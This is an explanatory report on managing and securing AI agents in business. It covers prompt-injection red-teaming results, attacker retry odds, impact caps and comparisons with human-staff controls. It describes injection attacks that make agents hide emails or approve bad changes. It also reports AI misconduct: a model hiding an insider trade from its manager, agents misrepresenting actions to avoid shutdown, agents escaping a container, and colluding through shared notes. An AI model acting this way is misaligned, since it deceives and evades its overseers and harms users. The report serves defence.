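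In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the final reply. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls part of a marketing email in the inbox. A successful attack makes the assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user sees a normal summary and misses the deadline.

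Attackers succeeded in 8,648 of 271,588 attempts, or about 3%. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* emphasises that at least one attack succeeded against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a company can reduce its risk considerably by choosing a more resistant model. A model's general ability was a poor guide to its resistance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a difficult science test, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often.

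A flaw in ordinary software usually affects only products that contain the same code, but many of these attacks worked on models from different companies. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks, those that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. One template, which tells the model that it is inside a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. If a company switches suppliers after an attack, the same wording may work on the new model.

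Unlike most real attackers, the competitors could see the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit on how vulnerable the models are within a single turn. However, the competitors couldn't spread an attack over several exchanges, as a real attacker might.

The models are also old by now. Of the collected attacks, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, a later addition to the study, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is a real improvement, but the figures probably overstate it, because nobody had designed the attacks to work on the newer model.

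*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes an earlier competition that collected 1.8 million attacks on agents using 22 models. More than 60,000 of the attacks led the agent to break its rules, a success rate that is also about 3%, though the tasks were different. According to Reflection AI, Gray Swan repeated its more recent competition through August 2026, and a bug bounty (a scheme that pays people to report flaws) now targets the harnesses of agents already in use.

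### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

A failure rate of 1% would be respectable for an employee who answers complaints, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

This is the rule of three from the attacker's side. A better model increases the number of attempts needed.

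| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of success |
|---|---|
| 8.5% | 34 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Halving the success rate from 1% to 0.5% means the attacker has to send about 300 more emails, which costs almost nothing if a program writes them. The reduction helps more when each attempt is expensive, for example if the attacker has to place a real order before complaining about it.

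Real attempts aren't independent. In the competition, Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, or roughly 324 per scenario. If every attempt had had the same 0.5% chance of success and competitors had spread their attempts evenly, about 30 scenarios would have had at least one success, but only 13 did. Some tasks are evidently much harder to hijack than others, so an average rate may overstate or understate the danger to a particular agent.

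Once an attack has worked, though, the next attempt is far more likely to succeed. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An attacker who needed 300 emails to get the first refund from the grocer might need only two to get the next.

David C suggests watching for failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works. The grocer could suspend a customer account after several refused refund requests. But anyone who knows which model the grocer uses can build a similar agent and refine the attack there, so that the grocer sees only the version that works.

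### Limiting impact when no patch exists

If the grocer switches its order search to parameterised queries, the 300th attempt at SQL injection has no better chance than the first. A supplier can't fix a model this way, because no single line of code makes it follow planted instructions. Training the model on known attacks makes them less likely to work, but a reworded version may still succeed.

Products that surround the model with extra defences have the same weakness. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that attackers who adapt to such defences can get past them. In one part of the work, people competed to defeat five defences across ten models.

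Limits on impact therefore have to provide some of the protection that patches give other software. The grocer's daily cap of $5,000 holds on the 300th attempt just as it did on the first. To compare the two kinds of improvement using invented figures, suppose that an attack has a 2% chance of succeeding on any given day and would cost $100,000 without the cap.

| Change | Chance of a successful attack | Loss if it succeeds | Expected loss per day |
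|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $100,000 | $2,000 |
| A more resistant model | 1% | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| The cap | 2% | $5,000 | $100 |
| Both | 1% | $5,000 | $50 |

The more resistant model is worth having, but the cap does much more.

Some harms, such as the disclosure of customers' addresses, are hard to cap. David C says that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. David C also warns buyers about any product that claims to stop prompt injection.

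The history of SQL injection is a reason to take this advice early. Attacks peaked around 2010, after SQL had become a core part of many websites, and safer defaults made the flaw rare only after a decade of breaches. David C fears that companies are now building language models into their applications in the same way, although a complete fix may never arrive this time.

### How agents can follow their rules and fail together

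Suppose the grocer adds two more agents. The complaints agent now marks a complaint as "confirmed" if the customer bought the product and the photograph shows the problem. A stock agent withdraws any product with 20 confirmed complaints in a day. A refund agent pays everyone who bought a withdrawn product that week.

The grocer then starts selling milk in which the cream rises to the top. Twenty customers send photographs of lumps, and the complaints agent confirms the complaints because the milk does have lumps. The stock agent withdraws the milk, and the refund agent pays 1,000 buyers $4 each, for a total of $4,000, which is within the daily cap.

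Nothing was wrong with the milk, and every agent followed its rules. The complaints agent used "confirmed" to mean that the photograph matched the complaint, but the stock agent's rule treated "confirmed" as proof of a faulty product. All three agents would have passed separate tests. The grocer could prevent this failure by requiring evidence that doesn't come from complaints, such as an employee opening a carton, before the stock agent can withdraw anything.

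Ordinary programs can also fail together, but the problem is worse with agents. They often pass each other free text, which the receiving agent may interpret differently, and one agent can take another's guess as fact. The Five Eyes agencies describe a hypothetical system with separate agents for planning, finding information and carrying out tasks. A small flaw makes the agents replan repeatedly and hand each other vague subtasks until the traffic strains the system. Some agents then produce invented results, which others accept as true. One agent picks a malicious tool, which sends harmful instructions back into the system and exposes sensitive data.

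No single fix would prevent all of this, but the agencies suggest several partial ones. Rate limits can interrupt agents that keep handing work to one another. A company can check critical facts against more than one source and separate the agents that read information from those that act on it. The agencies recommend investigating failures with Causal Analysis using System Theory, a method for finding causes in the whole system, not just in the component that failed last.

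### Which software controls still apply

Most of an agent system, including the harness, the tools and the payment system, is ordinary software, though the model may be unpredictable. The agencies' view that AI systems are IT systems is therefore right for much of what a company has to protect.

An inventory is as useful for agents as for servers, since nobody can update or switch off an agent they don't know about. The agencies recommend keeping a registry of approved agents, comparing it periodically with the agents that are running, and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't on it.

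Supply-chain checks matter even more for agents than for ordinary software, because an agent may choose its own tools. Attackers can publish a malicious tool under a name close to a legitimate one, and agents are more likely to choose tools with persuasive descriptions. The agencies advise companies to allow only approved versions of approved tools, and to ask suppliers for a software bill of materials, a list of a product's components. The company can then look up which of its agents contain a component found to be flawed. The list can also identify the model an agent uses, though not how that model will respond to unusual input such as a strange email.

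Zero-trust access also carries over from ordinary software to agents. Under this approach, a system checks the identity and permissions behind every request, even one from inside the company's network. This suits agents well, because a hijacked agent is already inside that network. But it still has valid credentials and can pass these checks, so the company also needs narrow permissions and caps.

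Patching the code around the model is still essential. The agents that escaped OpenAI's container in July 2026 used a Linux flaw that was already public. SQL injection is also possible if the complaints agent's database tool pastes the model's text into a query, because an attacker could plant an instruction that gets the model to write malicious SQL. A parameterised query would completely fix that part of the problem.

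### Whether bank rules on model risk cover agents

Banks have long used software whose behaviour nobody wrote out in full. A credit-scoring model, for example, estimates from past data how likely a borrower is to repay. American regulators issued guidance on the risks of such models in 2011, and that guidance is an obvious place to look for rules on agents.

The current version of the model risk guidance excludes AI agents. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced the 2011 guidance in April 2026 together with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The OCC's bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), covers model development and testing, checks on models' results, and monitoring. It leaves out generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore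 applies to a conventional credit-scoring model but not to an AI agent that acts on the score. It sets no enforceable standards, even for the models it covers.

Tolomia (2026) reports in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now question banks about AI governance, suppliers and kill switches during routine examinations.

In November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for these questions in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin named after the US government's new term for AI. According to a footnote, April's principles apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic, and the new framework is more applicable to generative and agentic models. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, since it can add to risks that banks already manage, such as credit and operational risk. It also suggests classifying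 systems by the possible consequences of failure rather than by technical sophistication. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework says certain principles from the older discipline of model risk management "may be instructive" for these systems. But a bank may need to change how often and how independently it checks them, because their outputs vary and suppliers may update them continuously. The framework also suggests counting an agent's permissions as part of what an attacker can exploit, and monitoring for rare, serious failures as well as average performance.

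The law firm notes that the framework creates no new requirements for banks but shows what examiners may ask. In April the three regulators also said they planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including agents, so their joint guidance may later cover agents.

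## Where agents differ from human staff

OpenAI's enterprise guide compares how an employee, a conventional program and an agent process invoices. All three can pay an approved invoice, but they behave differently when the document-signing subscription from the earlier example is about to lapse.

| | Employee | Conventional program | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to the lapsing subscription | Recognises a new commitment and refers it upwards | Stops, because its rules don't cover renewals | May infer that renewal serves the task and try to pay |
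| Main control | An approval policy for the role | Fixed validation rules | Authority limited to the task, plus independent approval |

The program stops because its developers didn't program it to do anything else. The employee could renew the subscription, but knows that a contract binds the company, knows whom to ask and would be held responsible for a bad guess. The agent has much the same freedom to act as the employee, but the company can't rely on the same restraints. A good model will often ask first, especially if instructed to, but nothing outside the model forces it to.

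Employers are used to relying on unwritten restraints. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that people who act on someone else's behalf owe that person a legal duty of loyalty, which in theory spares employers from listing everything employees may and may not do. Most controls on staff rest on similar assumptions, several of which fail for AI agents.

### Hiring checks and probation

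Before giving a new clerk access to anything valuable, an employer may check identity documents, criminal records and work history. These checks work because a person has one continuous past, which other people have recorded. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) considers how such checks might apply to AI. Paul Martin used to run the British government's centre for protecting national infrastructure, and Sarah Mercer is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute.

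Martin and Mercer found that none of the checks on human staff carries over directly to AI agents, though some have rough equivalents. A model card, which summarises a model's purpose and test results, resembles a CV, but the supplier usually writes it and there are no references to back it up. The place where developers built the model is a little like a candidate's nationality. Martin and Mercer suggest that an organisation such as the UK AI Security Institute could keep records of models' wrongdoing, which would work like criminal records.

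Vetting has limits for people too. Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders (trusted people who abuse their access) became harmful only after they joined. Employers therefore add probation and keep monitoring staff afterwards. Probation relies on the clerk still being the same person next year, but a supplier can replace an agent's model overnight. An agent can also change more slowly through what Martin and Mercer call "prompt-rot", as well-meaning developers keep adjusting its instructions. Models may also behave differently when tested, so a clean trial period is weaker evidence about an agent than about a clerk.

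### Judgement

Employees often make up for bad rules. In SC Media's *A five-part plan for managing AI agents*, Microsoft vice president Rudra Mitra says that people who could open a sensitive spreadsheet not meant for them often know better than to do so, whereas an agent works within whatever access it technically has. A company's file permissions may have caused no trouble for ten years only because staff were discreet, so that record doesn't show that the permissions are safe for an agent.

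Employees also notice when a task has become too sensitive to pass on. Gabison and Xian (2025) point out in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that an agent may not recognise this without clear instructions. The grocer's clerk would hesitate before sending a customer's medical complaint to an outside translator, but the agent might need a rule against it, which someone has to think of beforehand.

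Martin and Mercer describe an early experiment in which a model received an insider tip about a share, traded on it despite management's disapproval and then hid the reason from its manager. They think most people would have taken the disapproval as a reason not to trade, but that the model missed this implication. Current models are much better at following such hints. Human traders have also done the same thing knowing it was wrong, which is why employers and governments don't rely on judgement alone.

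### Deterrence and responsibility

A clerk who steals from a grocer risks dismissal and prison, but an agent has no wages, career or liberty to lose. The grocer can switch off an agent that misbehaves, which prevents further harm much as dismissal would, but it doesn't make other agents more careful.

Threatening an agent could backfire. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may misrepresent their actions to avoid being shut down, so a threat in the instructions might lead an agent to conceal what it does. Rewards shape a model's behaviour during training, but the supplier controls that process. Gabison and Xian note that anyone who wants to change an agent's incentives must either understand what "motivates" it or assume that it responds as a person would. Martin and Mercer suggest deterring outsiders who might tamper with agents. This makes more sense because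 those people can be imprisoned.

Since an agent bears no liability, responsibility stays with people and organisations. OpenAI's guide assigns responsibility for the outcome to whoever deployed the agent. A supplier that runs the agent on its own platform often does much of the work to secure the service, but the customer still has to decide who may use the agent, what data it receives and which actions need approval.

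Gabison and Xian describe three ways in which American courts could hold a company liable for its agent, by analogy with employees:

- **Negligent selection:** the company chose the agent without reasonable checks.
- **Negligent supervision:** the company failed to monitor or control it properly.
- **Vicarious liability:** the company pays because the agent caused the harm while doing the company's work, even if the company itself was careful.

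Unlike an employee, an agent can't consent to work for an employer. Many legal scholars would rather treat a harmful agent as a defective product, which could make its manufacturer liable even if the manufacturer had been careful. Gabison and Xian recommend that suppliers and customers divide the liability by contract. The grocer should therefore find out who bears the loss from a wrong refund before the agent pays one.

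California's *AB 316* bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. The law doesn't make a company liable for everything its agent does. Defendants can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that someone else was partly at fault, according to AGORA's *California AB 316*, an entry in a database of AI laws.

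The threat of prison can deter a clerk at the moment he or she is tempted to steal. With an agent, legal liability can still deter carelessness, but only among the managers who set the agent's limits, perhaps months before anything goes wrong.

### Why a second copy is a weak second signature

Many companies don't let the person who requests a payment also approve it. This separation of duties catches mistakes because two people tend to overlook different things. It also discourages theft, because a thief needs an accomplice and the person they approach may report them.

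Suppose two reviewers check the grocer's refunds, and each misses 10% of the wrong ones. If their misses are independent, together they miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If they both miss the same ones, together they still miss 10%, and the second reviewer adds expense without catching any more errors.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the cases in between. If the reviewers miss fractions *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the errors, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share that both miss is:

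*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

When both reviewers miss 10%, this comes to 1% + 9% × *ρ*.

| Correlation between misses | Share both miss | Missed out of 1,000 wrong refunds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.26 | 3.3% | 33 |
| 0.36 | 4.2% | 42 |
| 1 | 10% | 100 |

The two middle correlations come from tests in which 15 models judged whether statements were true. With one method of reading verdicts from the models' internal activity, errors had an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. This difference had little practical effect, since both models in a pair accepted about 9% of the false statements whether or not they came from the same family. Differences in accuracy between models had more effect, so a company choosing a reviewing model should consider its error rate before its family.

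Two copies of one model don't make identical mistakes, because their output varies from run to run. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested reviewers on 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two fresh copies of the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors between them. When a model from another company replaced one copy, the pair found 56.7%. But this mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from a more capable reviewer rather than a more independent one. Song also couldn't fully verify the records of the same-model reviews.

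The reviewer's ability matters. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Xiang, Zhang and colleagues had two models write programs for 116 tasks and then review the programs without running them.

| Writer | Passed without review | After review by Claude Opus 4.7 | After review by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 improved its own work considerably, so a second copy of a model can be worth using as a reviewer. Claude repaired three of its own programs and broke three others. GPT-5.5 made Claude's work worse, which it could do because reviewers were able to rewrite the programs. A refund reviewer should only be able to approve or refuse refunds, so that a weak reviewer can block a good refund but not create a bad one.

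Better models may not solve the problem of shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

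Adding more AI reviewers doesn't help much either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related. Because their errors overlapped, the nine provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

People share mistakes too, but apparently less often. Kohli estimated that ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on the same kinds of question. The comparison may favour people, because the answer counted as correct was the one most human annotators had chosen. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) similarly reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

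A company also can't work out how often a whole panel of models will fail together just from how often pairs of them do. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 suppliers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, more than twice as many as expected from the correlations between pairs. No vote among the models could have produced the right answer to any of those 17.

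These studies measure honest mistakes, but an attacker can look for wording that works on both reviewers. Even *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that agents should replace human reviewers of code, warns that an attacker could plant a comment instructing a reviewing agent to approve a dangerous change. Gray Swan's competition showed that attacks that succeed once against a model often succeed again, so an email that deceives the grocer's refund agent has a good chance of deceiving a second copy that reads it. The risk of being reported also doesn't reliably keep agents from cooperating in wrongdoing, as the shared notes in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident showed.

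Dividing access between agents is still useful, because it works even if they make the same mistakes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend separate roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries between them. The grocer could let one agent read complaints and another pay refunds, with only an order number and an amount passing between them. A customer's email could then influence the amount but couldn't give the paying agent instructions. For the second signature, the grocer should use a different kind of check, such as a comparison with the delivery records. For the few largest refunds, a person can look at the photograph.

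### Insider-risk programmes

Employers with valuable secrets also watch for trusted people who misuse their access. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), Pistillo, Stix and colleagues want the US government to extend its insider-risk programmes to AI models in sensitive work. They report that GenAI.mil, the American military's AI platform, has more than 1.3 million users, and that agents built on it may work with some of the military's most sensitive unclassified data.

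The definition of insider risk fits agents well. The official US version covers people who use authorised access to do harm "wittingly or unwittingly", so nobody has to establish whether an agent intended anything. But most of the rules apply only to a "person" or "personnel", and Pistillo and colleagues argue that this leaves a gap. They recommend testing models under hostile conditions that resemble their jobs, monitoring them continuously and deciding in advance which behaviour would lead to a model losing its access.

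They also call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people, which goes too far. Much of their evidence of sabotage and blackmail comes from experiments, and they acknowledge that models may not behave that way in real use. Three of the four work at Apollo Research, which tests models for this kind of behaviour and could benefit if such testing were required. Their recommendations are still sensible, because monitoring and a plan for withdrawing access are useful even if the harm comes from an ordinary mistake.

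Insider-risk programmes look for warning signs that agents don't have, such as large debts, a grudge or a change in mood that colleagues might notice. Martin and Mercer say that specialists still struggle to predict which people will become harmful, and it is even harder to know what to look for in a model. Software that detects unusual behaviour can monitor agents as well as staff, but a model update may change the agent's normal behaviour.

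Martin and Mercer also suggest having models from different suppliers check one another, much as colleagues might notice an employee behaving oddly. The measurements of shared errors make this less promising. A monitor from another supplier may catch some misconduct, but a lack of alerts is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

When a clerk steals, the employer has no particular reason to suspect the clerk at the next desk, but when an agent misuses its access because of a fault in its model, every agent running that model may have the same fault. The company should suspend or restrict them all until it knows the cause.

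### What is easier with agents

Agents also have advantages over staff. A company can issue new access for every task, which would be impractical with people. It can record every message and tool call, a level of surveillance that employees would resent. Martin and Mercer caution that a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached a decision, but they add that people's explanations of their own decisions can be unreliable too.

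The grocer can test copies of its agent far more thoroughly than it can test a job applicant. It could give 1,000 copies the same complaint and change one detail each time, such as the customer's name or the price of the milk. An applicant would give up long before the end and would remember the earlier versions. Each copy of the agent sees only one version, so the grocer can tell more easily which detail changed the decision.

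A company can also correct or stop every copy of an agent at once. Retraining 50 clerks takes weeks and some of them will forget, whereas a change to an agent's instructions, good or bad, reaches every copy the same day.

Stopping every copy also leaves the work undone. If an employee needs three minutes for a refund, the grocer's 1,000 daily refunds would take 50 hours, a full day's work for more than six people. If the grocer has let those people go, it may hesitate to stop the agent. The grocer should keep enough trained staff to handle urgent complaints, and decide beforehand which refunds can wait.

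### Digital employees or a separate kind of identity

Some suppliers now market agents as employees that a company can "hire". The idea has practical appeal because companies already have systems for registering new staff, assigning managers, reviewing access and closing accounts. Mitra argues in SC Media that agents need "human-grade access controls" and the same policies that apply to human users and software accounts. By this reasoning, most problems with agents are old weaknesses in access management that companies should have fixed anyway.

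Familiar procedures might also help organisations find agents they don't know about. Mitra cites a survey commissioned by Microsoft, in which 29% of employees had used unapproved agents for work. A manager who already has to register new staff may find it natural to register agents too. Microsoft sells software for managing both staff accounts and agents, so it has a commercial interest in this approach.

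OpenAI wants companies to keep agents' identities separate from those of their workforce. Staff accounts are designed for one person who stays recognisably the same for years, whereas an agent may run as 50 copies for a minute each and use a different model the next day. OpenAI therefore recommends identifying an agent by a combination of details, including its software components, the running program and the current task. If a refund goes wrong, an investigator needs to know which version of the agent paid it and for whom, and an account name like "complaints assistant" wouldn't show either.

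Treating agents as employees also encourages companies to give them access by role, which Noyan considers an unnecessary compromise for agents. Calling agents "employees" may lead managers to expect from them the judgement that made this compromise tolerable for human staff.

The two sides agree on much of the practical work. Mitra and OpenAI both recommend a register of agents, narrow permissions and close monitoring, and Mitra also wants agents to have their own identities. They disagree mostly about which assumptions about human staff also apply to agents. Comparing the two is useful when it leads a company to ask who manages an agent and when its access should end, but misleading when it leads the company to assume that the agent will know when to ask for help.

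*How to Count AIs* (2026) distinguishes a "thin" identity, which links an agent to the people who answer for it, from a "thick" identity, which would let the law hold the agent itself to account. It argues that the law will need both, because agents will pursue goals in ways that the people they act for can't predict. But agents generally own nothing with which to pay a fine. Holding the agent responsible instead of its owner could also revive the excuse that California has just abolished.

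For now, a basic identity record is enough for the grocer's refund agent. The grocer can register the agent as a separate kind of account that lists the model's version, the agent's tools and refund limits, and the name of the employee responsible for it. If that employee leaves, the agent should lose its access until someone else accepts responsibility.
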